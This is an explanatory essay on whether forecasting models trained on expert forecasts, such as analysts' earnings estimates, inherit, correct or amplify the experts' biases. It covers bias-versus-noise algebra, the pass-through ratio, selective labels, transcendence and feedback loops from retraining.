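# Do AI forecasters trained on expert forecasts inherit the experts' biases?

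## Expert forecasts, their biases, and how they reach a machine

Economists, doctors and stock analysts make forecasts that often err in one direction. A forecasting program can learn from these experts, for instance by training on their past forecasts. It might then copy the experts' error, correct it or make it larger. The question is which of these happens, and under what conditions.

Company earnings are a good place to study bias in expert forecasts, because analysts publish many forecasts and each company later reports its actual earnings. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) compares the two for US companies between 1986 and 2019. Forecasts made two years ahead averaged $1.77 a share, while actual earnings averaged $1.39. The forecasts were 38 cents too high on average, or about 28% of actual earnings.

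### Signed error, bias and noise

The signed error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, which is +$0.38 in the example. For earnings, a positive signed error means the forecast was too optimistic. Bias is the part of the error that repeats in one direction, either across all cases or for some recognisable kind of case, such as small companies or companies whose profits have just fallen. Noise is the part that varies from case to case or from expert to expert and averages out.

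Researchers usually score forecasts by mean squared error: they square each error and take the average, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. This score splits exactly into two pieces. Write each signed error as $e = b + u$, where $b$ is the average error and $u$ is whatever remains, with an average of zero. Squaring gives $b^2 + 2bu + u^2$. The middle term averages to zero because $u$ does, which leaves squared bias plus variance:

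$$\mathrm{E}[e^2] = b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Suppose three analysts' forecasts for one company are too high by 10, 30 and 50 cents. The average error, or bias, is 30 cents, so the squared bias is 900. The errors differ from that average by −20, 0 and 20, so the variance is about 267. These add up to the mean squared error of about 1,167, the average of 100, 900 and 2,500. Averaging the three forecasts removes the variance but leaves the 30-cent bias.

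However, the variance term can include predictable errors as well as noise. If analysts overshoot by 20 cents for half of all companies and undershoot by 20 cents for the other half, the overall bias is zero and all of the error is counted as variance. Yet anyone who can tell the two halves apart can predict every error. A machine could learn that kind of bias just as easily as a uniform one, and it wouldn't show up in an overall average.

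In *Noise in Expectations*, De Silva and Thesmar (2021) try to separate bias from noise in analysts' forecasts. They define bias as the part of the gap between the forecast and a good statistical forecast that public data can predict, and noise as the forecaster's own unpredictable scatter. They estimate that the noise is about 60% as large as the bias, which is a lot given that they use the consensus forecast (the mean or median of analysts' current forecasts for one company and period), where much individual scatter has already cancelled out. The consensus is less noisy for companies with more analysts, but the noise doesn't fall to zero however many analysts there are, so some of the scatter is probably shared by all of them.

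### How analysts forecast, and how researchers keep score

Most of these analysts work for brokerages and investment banks. Each follows a set of companies, reads their accounts, talks to their managers and publishes estimates of their earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Analysts revise these estimates as news arrives. The main archive, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (I/B/E/S), stores forecasts for periods from one quarter to five years ahead, along with the earnings companies later report.

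Calculating signed errors from that archive requires several choices, some of which affect the result. *Aggregating Artificially Intelligent Earnings Forecasts* (Chhaochharia, Kumar and colleagues) keeps only each analyst's last forecast before the announcement, drops records with impossible dates, and uses the median forecast as the consensus. It divides the error by the share price so that companies with $5 and $500 shares can be compared, and caps the most extreme 1% of errors at each end. The consensus for the median announcement in its data comes from only four analysts.

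Stock splits can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose an analyst forecasts earnings of $2.00 per share, and the company then splits each share into two and reports $1.00. The forecast was exactly right, but the raw data show a $1.00 miss. Van Binsbergen's team put both figures on the same share basis using separate price records, because the archive's own split-adjusted files introduce rounding errors.

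### How large the optimism is

The averages that van Binsbergen and colleagues report show the pattern across horizons fairly clearly. The last column is the squared mean error divided by the mean squared error, which is a rough figure because the underlying numbers are averages over months.

| Forecast made | Mean forecast | Mean reported earnings | Mean signed error | Squared bias as share of mean squared error |
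|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | $0.319 | $0.291 | +$0.028 | 1% |
| Two quarters ahead | $0.376 | $0.323 | +$0.053 | 3% |
| Three quarters ahead | $0.413 | $0.341 | +$0.072 | 4% |
| One year ahead | $1.320 | $1.167 | +$0.154 | 3% |
| Two years ahead | $1.771 | $1.387 | +$0.384 | 7% |

The first three rows cover a single quarter's earnings and the last two a full year's, so dollar amounts are comparable only within each group. Within each group, optimism grows with the forecast horizon. Every mean error is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the last column shows that overall bias is a small part of analysts' forecast error. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, found the same in earlier data, where the bias was persistent, smaller for large companies, and very small next to the total forecast error.

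In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) repeated the earlier exercise as a side comparison, using about 460,000 forecasts of US companies from 2012 to 2019. These more recent forecasts were still too high on average and still converged on the outcome as the announcement approached. When the researchers reshuffled errors at random among the analysts covering each company, the spread of accuracy across analysts stayed much the same. This suggests that a developer couldn't avoid the optimism by training only on the analysts with the best records.

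Analysts' start-of-year earnings estimates for the S&P 500 index of large US companies were too high by an average of 6.2% over 2000–2024, according to the data firm FactSet. The error varies a great deal from year to year. For 2024, the estimate was $244.46 and the result was $243.02, a difference of 0.6%. Analysts now expect $427.70 for 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). An average-sized overestimate would mean reported earnings of roughly $403, but the variation between years makes that figure very uncertain.

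### The walk-down

Analysts' forecasts often go from too high to too low shortly before the earnings announcement. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) tracked the median forecast month by month from 1984 to 2001. In every subperiod it started too high and came down as the announcement approached. In the 1980s it was still slightly too high at the end. From 1992 it fell below the eventual figure, at first about two months before the announcement and later about three. The final gap was only about one cent, but that is enough for a company to "beat" expectations.

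They attribute this to managers talking analysts down to a target the company can beat, so that the managers get a good share price when they sell. Company insiders mostly trade just after earnings announcements. Companies had met or beaten the last forecast in 66% of the quarters when insiders were net sellers in that window, compared with 54% of other quarters.

Most companies still beat the final forecast. By October 23, 2026, 83% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported for the quarter had done so, against a five-year average of 78%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). Analysts usually walk their estimates down during a quarter, but not always. Butters (2026), in *Analysts Made Largest Increases to Quarterly EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies*, reports that estimates for the second quarter of 2026 rose by 3.4%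 during the quarter.

Analysts' optimism therefore depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. A model that imitated forecasts made two years ahead would pick up a large upward bias, whereas one that imitated the last median forecast before an announcement might well pick up a slight downward bias.

### Why analysts err upwards

Conflicts of interest are the most familiar explanation. An analyst's employer may want to be paid to sell a company's new shares (underwriting), and the analyst wants to keep access to the company's managers. Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann (2008), in *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?*, model the second motive as a trade in which the analyst gives up some accuracy for better access to private information. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please managers gave company guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified,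 and that their banks tended to win underwriting business afterwards. This explanation also fits the walk-down, since the same analysts can be optimistic about the long term and follow management's lower guidance in the short term.

Sales of new shares probably don't fully explain the bias in analysts' forecasts. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003), in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, dropped every company that had sold new shares within a year of the forecast, and the pattern of errors in their quarterly data stayed qualitatively the same.

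When pessimistic analysts stop covering a company, the average forecast can be too optimistic even if every published forecast is honest. Suppose five analysts privately expect earnings per share of $1.00, $0.95, $0.90, $0.70 and $0.60, an average of $0.83. If the two with the lowest forecasts stay silent to avoid offending the company, the published average is $0.95. Work by Anna Scherbina, cited by van Binsbergen's team, provides some evidence for this. She found that when more analysts stop revising their forecasts for a company, its earnings tend to disappoint.

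Experts also make plain cognitive errors. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of research by Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma, reports that analysts' forecasts of earnings growth were consistently too high over 2005–2023. During the 2008 financial crisis, analysts followed recent trends, gave little weight to credit and bond-market signals that had already moved, and showed little sign of learning from past misses. De Silva and Thesmar propose a model in which such errors would grow with the forecast horizon. In it, forecasters mix a reasoned estimate with a mental default tied to current earnings, and they rely more on the default when the future is harder to predict.

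The last explanation is that the forecasts may not be mistakes by the analyst's own standard. Earnings are skewed because a company can lose far more in a disastrous year than it gains in a good one. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share in nine years out of ten and loses $1.00 in the tenth, for an average of $0.80. An analyst who wants the smallest average miss, regardless of direction, should forecast $1.00 every year. That forecast misses by 20 cents on average, while a forecast of $0.80 misses by 36 cents. The signed error of the $1.00 forecast averages +$0.20, which is bias under the definition above. A machine can inherit this bias, but more careful thinking by the analyst would not remove it.

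### Is it just a few very large misses?

Skewness raises an objection to the whole finding, because the same data can show optimism, pessimism or no bias depending on the statistic. Abarbanell and Lehavy examined 33,548 quarterly consensus forecasts from 1985 to 1998, taking the last one before each announcement. On average the forecasts were too high by 0.126% of the share price, which their tables report as a negative error. But the median error was exactly zero, and forecasts were too low more often (48%) than too high (40%). Removing roughly the worst 3% of disappointments brings the average close to zero.

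Part of the apparent bias may come from how earnings are measured. The very large misses cluster in companies that book big one-off charges, such as write-downs. Analysts usually exclude these charges from their forecasts, so comparing the forecasts with earnings that include them makes analysts look more optimistic than they are. But this mismatch can't explain everything, because large misses are still linked to one-off charges when the charges are also removed from reported earnings. Companies also have some freedom over when they recognise costs. An analyst who forecasts the underlying business correctly will look too optimistic if managers add extra costs to an already bad quarter, and too pessimistic if they raise earnings slightly above a target.

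Researchers still dispute how much of the small-beat pattern comes from companies and how much from analysts. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, find 2.43 small beats for every small miss. The ratio falls to 1.49 once they remove a bias they can predict from analysts' behaviour. An analyst with news to convey changes the price target or recommendation but revises the earnings forecast in the same report too little. They estimate that analysts account for about 66% of the imbalance.

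The objection is strong for forecasts made just before an announcement. It is much weaker at longer horizons, because Richardson and colleagues used medians, which a few disastrous results barely affect, and still found that forecasts made early in the year were too high in every subperiod. A test for inherited bias should therefore report both the median and the mean, and should take forecasts and outcomes from a source that defines earnings the same way for both.

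### Four routes into a machine

Expert forecasts can reach a machine in at least four ways, and the machine's chance of detecting the experts' errors is different for each.

- **As labels.** A label is the value that a model is trained to predict. A developer might use analysts' forecasts as labels because the outcomes don't exist yet, or are scarce. Training then rewards the model for agreeing with the analysts, including where they are wrong.
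- **As inputs during training.** Here the label is the outcome, and the expert forecast is one of the facts the model may use to predict it. The main model of van Binsbergen and colleagues works like this: it learns from reported earnings, and analysts' forecasts are among its most important inputs. If forecasts were regularly too high in the training data, the model can learn to mark them down.
- **As text read in pretraining.** Large language models first learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text. That text can include analysts' reports and news stories that quote the consensus, mixed in with later stories about what companies really earned. Nobody has marked which number was the forecast and which the truth, or paired them up.
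- **As an anchor in the prompt.** A user can paste the consensus into a question before asking for an estimate. The model need not have learned anything from analysts beforehand. The number may simply pull its answer closer, as an opening price does in a negotiation.

A single system can combine several of these routes. A language model may be trained on years of analyst commentary, trained further on outcomes, and then given today's consensus in its prompt. If its forecast is too high, the error alone isn't enough to identify which route caused it.

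### Pass-through

What the error can show is how much of the experts' bias the machine ends up with. Pass-through measures this as a ratio, taken over the same cases:

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{model's mean signed error}}{\text{experts' mean signed error}}$$

A value near 0 means the model has corrected the bias, near 1 means it has inherited it, and above 1 means it has amplified it. A negative value means the model errs in the opposite direction.

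At the one-year horizon, the forecasts from van Binsbergen and colleagues' model were too high by 2.7 cents on average and the analysts' by 15.4 cents, so pass-through was 2.7 / 15.4, or about 0.18. At two years, the model's forecasts were too low by 0.4 cents and the analysts' too high by 38.4 cents, for a pass-through of −0.01. Going by the paper's test statistic, the one-year result is compatible with a model error of about −0.5 to +6 cents, and therefore with a pass-through of roughly 0 to 0.4. That range still rules out full inheritance at one year, which would be a pass-through of 1.

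The ratio becomes useless when the experts' bias is close to zero, as it can be just before an announcement, because dividing by a number near zero turns small errors into very large values. It can also hide biases that cancel. A model whose forecasts are too high for small companies and too low for large ones may have a ratio of 0, so the ratio needs computing separately for each kind of case. A value near 1 doesn't prove that the model copied the experts' bias, because a recession that nobody foresaw would make almost any forecaster's predictions too high that year, including those of a forecaster that didn't use analysts' forecasts.

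## What a model should learn from biased forecasts, in theory

Whether a model inherits its experts' bias depends mostly on what its developer trains it to predict. A model trained to predict the experts' forecasts should reproduce their bias almost exactly. A model trained to predict outcomes, with the forecasts among its inputs, should remove the bias, as long as the bias is stable and the inputs show where it occurs. A few lines of algebra are enough to derive both results and to show how each can fail.

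### Forecasts as labels

Write $x$ for the model's inputs and $\mu(x)$ for the average outcome among cases with those inputs. An expert's forecast $h$ is then truth plus bias plus noise:

$$h = \mu(x) + b(x) + u$$

Here $b(x)$ is the experts' bias for that kind of case, and the noise $u$ averages zero for every $x$. If the model predicts $m$ for these cases, its expected squared error against the forecasts is

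$$\mathrm{E}[(h-m)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(u \mid x) + (\mu(x) + b(x) - m)^2$$

The model can't change the first term. The second term is zero when $m = \mu(x) + b(x)$, so a flexible model with plenty of data removes the noise but keeps all of the bias, which means its pass-through is 1.

Such a model can still be more accurate than the experts. The three analysts in the earlier example had a mean squared error of about 1,167. A model that learned from them would be 30 cents too high every time, with a mean squared error of 900. So a developer who finds that the model is more accurate than the typical analyst has learned very little about whether it is biased.

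The noise cancels only if it averages zero for each kind of case, and with yes/no labels it usually doesn't. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) shows that random labelling mistakes bias a model unless false positives and false negatives are equally common. Suppose 10% of companies default on a loan and a reviewer records the wrong answer 5% of the time, at random. The reviewer mislabels defaults as non-defaults in 0.5% of all cases and non-defaults as defaults in 4.5%, because there are more non-defaults to get wrong. The recorded default rate is 14%, so the model will learn 14% instead of 10%.

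Leaving a variable out of the inputs may not stop a model from learning a bias tied to that variable. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy and treated the admissions scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores by an average of $b$ points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores without giving them the applicants' gender. For a model that learns its labels perfectly, they prove that

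$$\text{inherited gap} = 2b \times (\text{how far the inputs reveal gender})$$

The last factor ranges from 0, if the inputs reveal nothing about gender, to 1, if they reveal it completely. It was 0.91 in this data because essays and recommendation letters contain many clues to gender. About nine tenths of the artificial gap would therefore pass into the model's predictions. The same should be true if analysts are too optimistic about, for example, fashionable companies. Even if a developer deletes the column that marks a company as fashionable, the model should inherit most of the optimism if other inputs identify the same companies.

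Isley and colleagues also found a gender gap that the labels did not cause. Even on the unaltered scores, their model marked male versions of an application about 0.6 points lower than female versions, though with wide uncertainty. They think the inputs probably missed something relevant to the scores and correlated with gender, so the model used clues about gender instead. This matters for any test of inheritance because a model can have a consistent error that its experts never made.

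### Outcomes as labels, forecasts as inputs

Now suppose the developer trains the model on outcomes and supplies the expert forecast as an input. The simplest such model is a straight line, $\alpha + \beta h$. Least squares chooses the intercept $\alpha$ so that the average prediction equals the average outcome:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{E}[y] - \beta\,\mathrm{E}[h]$$

A constant upward bias raises the average forecast $\mathrm{E}[h]$, and the intercept falls by exactly enough to offset it. For example, the two-year forecasts studied by van Binsbergen and colleagues averaged $1.77, while actual earnings averaged $1.39. If the slope $\beta$ were 0.9 (a made-up value), the intercept would be 1.39 − 0.9 × 1.77, or about −$0.20. The model would turn a forecast of $2.00 into a prediction of $1.60, and its average signed error would be zero. The slope is usually below 1 because part of the variation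 in forecasts is noise, and discounting that noise makes the predictions more accurate.

A more flexible model can do the same for each kind of case. With enough data, its errors average zero in every group that its inputs distinguish, so it can correct a bias of +20 cents for small companies and −20 cents for large ones. Because it receives the analyst's forecast as an input, it can also use information that the analyst has about a company but that isn't in $x$. A model trained with forecasts as labels averages that information out along with the noise.

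The model can't fully correct a bias when its inputs don't show which forecasts are biased. Suppose half of all forecasts come from analysts whose banks want underwriting business, and these are 20 cents too high, while the rest are unbiased. If the inputs don't identify the bank, the best the model can do, ignoring noise, is subtract 10 cents from every forecast. Its own forecasts will then be 10 cents too high where the analyst was conflicted and 10 cents too low where the analyst was unbiased. Overall pass-through is zero, but it is 0.5 for the conflicted analysts.

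It also fails if the experts change. Say the bias was $b_0$ in the training data and is $b_1$ when the model goes into use, with everything else the same. The model's average signed error is then

$$\beta\,(b_1 - b_0)$$

With a slope of 0.9 and an old bias of 38 cents, the model does the following:

| Experts' new bias | Model's signed error | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| +60 cents | +20 cents | 0.33 |
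| +38 cents | 0 | 0 |
| +10 cents | −25 cents | −2.5 |
| 0 | −34 cents | undefined |

In the last two rows, the experts have improved, and the model is now worse than they are because it still corrects for an error they no longer make. Something like this could have happened to a model built in the 1980s on analysts' final forecasts before each announcement. From 1992, when the walk-down began to end slightly below actual earnings, the old correction would have pushed those forecasts further from the truth.

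### When experts decide which outcomes exist

So far we have assumed that outcomes are available for every case, but in many fields they exist only where an expert chose to act. For example, a bank sees repayment only on loans it granted. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that training on outcomes in this situation can reverse a bias against a group, not just remove it.

Their main example is police searches of two hypothetical groups. In each group, half of the people behave suspiciously. Of these, 40% carry contraband, compared with 10% of the others, so the true average is 25%. Officers see the behavior, but the data don't record it. In group A, they search only suspicious people and find contraband on 40% of them. They are biased against group B and search everyone in it, so they find contraband on 25%. A model that learns from completed searches will rate group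 A as riskier than group B, although the groups are identical. The more biased the officers are, the more the model favors the group they are biased against.

Hiring works in the opposite direction but produces the same result. A manager who is biased against a group hires only its strongest applicants, so the group's recorded performance looks unusually good, and a model trained on those records overpredicts how well the next applicant from that group will perform. The model's predictions become less accurate as the manager becomes more biased, but they err in the group's favor.

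The argument holds only if outcomes are missing for cases the expert passed over, the expert applies a different threshold to one group, and the expert sees something that the data omit. The outcome must also be measured correctly, so the argument would fail if officers planted evidence. The reversal also disappears if the developer changes the label. A model inherits the bias if it is trained to predict the officer's decision to search, or if it is trained on all stops with every unsearched person recorded as carrying nothing.

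Rambachan and Roth checked this on New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013. They kept only stops that led to a search, then deleted some of the searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias rose, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the top half of predicted risk, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more there.

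Reversal is probably not a big concern for listed companies, which report earnings whether or not analysts like them. It looks more relevant to venture capital. An investor who holds one group of founders to a higher standard will fund only the best of them, so a model trained on the results of funded companies would be too optimistic about that group.

### When expert labels still win

Forecasts can still be useful training labels because outcomes, though unbiased, are very noisy. A company either defaults or doesn't. If the true chance of default is 30% and an expert says 35%, that label is slightly wrong but much more informative than a single yes or no.

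Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average outcome for one kind of case and has $n$ examples. Averaging the outcomes gives an expected squared error of $\sigma_y^2/n$, where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of outcomes. Averaging the experts' forecasts gives $b^2 + \sigma_h^2/n$, where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of forecasts. Setting these equal gives the break-even sample:

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma_y^2 - \sigma_h^2}{b^2}$$

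An event with a 30% chance has an outcome variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecasts have a variance of 0.01 and average 5 percentage points too high, they make better labels than outcomes when there are fewer than (0.21 − 0.01) / 0.05² = 80 cases, and worse labels when there are more. Halving the bias would raise this threshold to 320 cases.

Choosing one or the other is wasteful, though. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out the best mixture for a related problem, in which human preference labels are scarce and accurate and labels from an AI system are plentiful and biased. The algebra carries over with outcomes in the place of the human labels and expert forecasts in the place of the AI labels. If forecasts are unlimited, the best weight on the outcomes is

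$$w = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + S/n}$$

where $S$ is the part of the outcome variance that the forecasts can't explain. If the forecasts carry no information about which individual cases turn out "yes", $S$ is the full 0.21 and the weight reaches one half at 84 cases. The table gives errors in squared percentage points.

| Cases with known outcomes | Outcomes only | Forecasts only | Best mixture | Share of experts' bias left in the mixture |
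|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105 | 30 | 20 | 81% |
| 80 | 26 | 26 | 13 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 8% |

The last column is the mixture's pass-through, $1-w$. So a developer who is only trying to minimize squared error should accept quite a lot of inherited bias when outcomes are scarce. Anyone who specifically wants an unbiased model can instead use the known outcomes to measure the experts' average error and subtract it from the plentiful forecasts. However, Frankel and colleagues show that such unbiased methods have an error that shrinks only as the number of trusted labels grows, however many of the other kind the developer adds. (The exception is when the two kinds of label are perfectly correlated.)

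If analysts' noise is unrelated to the surprises in earnings, the break-even number of outcomes for earnings forecasting is at most roughly 99 comparable cases one quarter ahead and 13 two years ahead. This limit is the variance of the forecast errors divided by squared bias. It uses the earlier figures, in which squared bias made up about 1% of analysts' mean squared error at one quarter and 7% at two years. The archives hold far more cases than that, which suggests that reported earnings are a better label than analysts' forecasts.

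This estimate assumes that cases are independent, but earnings from the same year aren't. A recession lowers many companies' earnings at once, so data on thousands of companies in one year may provide little more information about average bias than a handful of independent cases would. Training on expert labels is easiest to justify when outcomes are few or years away, as with rare events.

### Models that beat their experts

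The squared-error result implies that a model can be more accurate than its experts because it averages out their noise. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies the same effect in models that choose among options, such as chess moves or words. In its set-up, a randomly chosen expert labels each case, and the model learns the probability of each answer across the whole pool of experts.

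Their first proposition is that a model can't outperform the best expert if it picks answers at random with the probabilities it has learned. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

The result changes if the model favors its most probable answers. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model samples from the probabilities as learned, and close to 0 it nearly always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures beat the best expert exactly when this majority vote does. They then give two cases in which it does:

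- A single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. With ten options and a random pick 40% of the time, the expert is right 64% of the time and gives each wrong answer 4% of the time. The most probable answer is always the right one.
- Several experts each know one area and guess elsewhere. Take two experts who each know half of the questions and guess among ten options on the rest. Each scores 55%, but across the pair the right answer has a probability of 55% on every question and each wrong answer only 5%, so the majority vote scores 100%.

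They tested this by training separate chess models on human games from Lichess, with players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

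The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less varied data, and the moves in that dataset were less diverse in the positions where they could measure diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, the errors that stronger players still make would be shared. This explanation of one failed case is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the other differences between the datasets.

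Errors that experts share survive any amount of voting or averaging. Suppose each expert's error is a bias $b$, plus a shared mistake $s$ that varies from case to case, plus an individual mistake. Averaging $K$ experts gives

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{individual})}{K}$$

Adding experts shrinks only the last term. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If 60% of experts hold the same misconception and 40% know the right answer, a randomly chosen expert is right 40% of the time, but the majority vote is never right.

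*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect skill denoising and adds two other ways for a model to beat the experts, which can get past errors they share. In skill selection, experts write mostly about what they know, so most of the text on a topic comes from people who are right about it. With two experts, this requires that the one more likely to have written about a case also be, on average, the better one on it. In skill generalization, the model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could.

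They tested all three by training language models on text about invented people and places, written by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model got more than 80% right. In the selection tests, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept largely to their own subjects. Generalization was harder. The model correctly answered 34% of questions that required combining two experts' facts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its score rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

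None of these mechanisms does much to correct analysts' optimism. Analysts covering the same company largely share it, so voting doesn't remove it. Selection works only if some analysts are reliably better than others, and Knicker and colleagues found little sign that they are. Generalization is perhaps more promising for a language model. It might see forecasts in one article and results in another and infer that forecasts run high, though the experiments with invented facts don't test this.

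### How a small lean becomes a large one

A low temperature favors the most common answer, which removes individual experts' mistakes. The chess result implies that it also exaggerates any bias the experts share.

Suppose experts label 53% of cases "up" and 47% "down", nothing in the inputs helps to tell the cases apart, and in truth half go up. A model scored on how often its yes/no calls match the labels does best by calling "up" every time, since that matches 53% of them and any other policy matches fewer. The experts' lean of 3 percentage points has become a lean of 50, a pass-through of about 17. If the model states a probability instead, and its training uses squared error or the usual log score, its best answer is 53% and pass-through is 1. Against the true outcomes the constant "up" is right half the time, exactly as a coin flip would be, so the amplification buys no accuracy at all.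 (A later section covers an experiment on classifying faces that tests a similar case.)

Intermediate temperatures give intermediate results. The usual formula raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales, so 53% becomes 56% at a temperature of 0.5 and 77% at 0.1. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports a similar effect in image generators, where changing the sampling settings of an already trained model changes how biased its pictures are.

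This kind of amplification is largest where the model is unsure. If the inputs settle 60% of cases, half up and half down, and the labels in the other 40% are "up" 53% of the time, then the labels are "up" 51% of the time overall. The model, however, calls "up" 70% of the time, because it makes that call in every unsettled case. Better inputs would leave fewer cases unsettled.

Numerical forecasts are safer in this respect. A model that minimizes squared error and can shift all its predictions up or down will match the average of its labels on the training data. If it overstates the experts' bias for one kind of company, it must understate it for another. Overall pass-through can exceed 1 only for some other reason, such as a change in the mix of companies or a later step that turns the numbers into buy and sell calls.

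Experiments on image classifiers show which other conditions matter. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, gave networks a yes/no classification task and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. By inverting more of one class than the other, they could set how strongly group and label went together. They found the following:

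- Amplification occurred when the association was partial. With no association there was nothing to amplify, and with a perfect one there was no room to.
- It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class. When the class was easier, the networks tended to understate the bias.
- Networks with too little capacity amplified a great deal, apparently because they fell back on the easy cue. Very large networks also amplified more than medium-sized ones.
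- It was strong early in training and then declined, with a slight rise at the end.
- It was greatest for training sets of intermediate size.

Tuning for accuracy didn't minimize bias amplification either. Amplification was lowest with nearly three times as much regularization (the deliberate shrinking of a model's estimates) as gave the best accuracy. Hall and colleagues scored only yes/no predictions on images, so we have to guess how far these patterns apply to forecasting. An analogy would be a forecasting model that learns to recognize a technology company much faster than it learns to read a balance sheet, and relies on the company's sector while it still reads balance sheets poorly.

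Later theory partly explains this. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove that when one group dominates the data, standard training can spend a long time learning only that group's pattern. In one test, where the minority made up about 3% of the images, they started a network with the weights that best fitted the majority alone, then trained it on all the data. It took 469 more passes through the data to reach weights that also fitted the minority, though the two sets of weights differed by only 0.6%. A developer who stopped early would probably not notice that the network had yet to learn the minority's pattern, because the average error barely changes.

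*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives exact formulas for a simpler model, regularized linear regression. "Bias" here means a difference in test error between two groups, so the results don't translate into pass-through. In this model, training on both groups together can produce a larger gap than training a separate model for each. The gap depends on the number of inputs and parameters relative to the amount of data, and there may be a best amount of regularization or training time. Some gaps remain however large the model is. Bachoc and colleagues say that a general theory of amplification "remains largely open", which seems right because each of these results depends so much on its set-up.

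### Retraining on forecasts the model has influenced

Once experts can see a model's forecasts, the next round of training data is partly the model's own work. Let $b_0$ be the experts' unaided bias and $B_t$ the bias of the forecasts they publish in round $t$. A model with pass-through $k$ trains on these and ends up with a bias of $kB_t$. In the next round the experts move a share $a$ of the way from their own view towards the model's:

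$$B_{t+1} = (1-a)\,b_0 + a k B_t$$

If $ak$ is below 1, this settles where $B_{t+1} = B_t$, which gives

$$B^* = \frac{1-a}{1-ak}\,b_0$$

Suppose experts move 40% of the way to the model's forecast ($a = 0.4$) and the model's bias is 1.5 times theirs ($k = 1.5$). Starting from 1, the experts' bias rises to 1.2, 1.32 and then 1.39, and approaches 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times its original size. The model's bias approaches 2.25 times the experts' original bias. If $ak$ is 1 or more, as it is when experts move 80% of the way to the same model, the bias grows without limit.

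The formula also shows that the model's influence on experts does not by itself change their average bias. With $k = 1$, the bias stays at its original level whatever the value of $a$. With $k$ below 1, it shrinks, so a model that corrects half the bias ($k = 0.5$) would bring experts with $a = 0.4$ down to 0.75 of their original level. The loop increases the bias only if the model amplifies it ($k$ above 1).

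This result depends heavily on the assumption that experts form their own view with the original bias $b_0$ in every round. If they start from their last published forecasts instead, the bias is multiplied by $1 + a(k-1)$ each round. In the example this factor is 1.2, so the bias keeps growing. Real experts are presumably somewhere in between, since they remember old forecasts but also see new earnings.

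Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyze a similar loop and reach a more reassuring result. In each round people label $H$ new examples without the model's influence, the current model labels $M$ more, and a new model trains on everything so far. If each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$, the bias never drifts from the original human level by more than

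$$\frac{H+M}{H}\,\delta$$

That is 5 times $\delta$ when the model supplies 80% of new labels and twice $\delta$ when it supplies half. The loop always settles because each model adds at most a fixed amount of bias, while in the version above it multiplies the existing bias. If the model in the example added 0.5 each round, with $a$ still 0.4, the experts' bias would settle at 1.33 times its starting level instead of 1.5. Which version is more accurate depends on whether amplification grows with the bias. Hall and colleagues found that it generally did until the bias was nearly complete.

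The size of $\delta$ made a big difference in their experiments. They built an image collection in which half the pictures were dogs. When the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over the whole run. In a second collection, which showed activities, 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as women, and after 16 rounds this had risen to 97%.

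Models that reproduce the spread of their training data were much more stable than models that pick the most likely answer, for the reason given above. In a text experiment, Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The average number per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, but from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text. The second increase exceeded the theoretical limit, which assumes a degree of faithfulness to the training data that this kind of search doesn't provide. A forecaster that publishes probabilities should therefore be safer to retrain on than one that publishes only the outcome it considers most likely.

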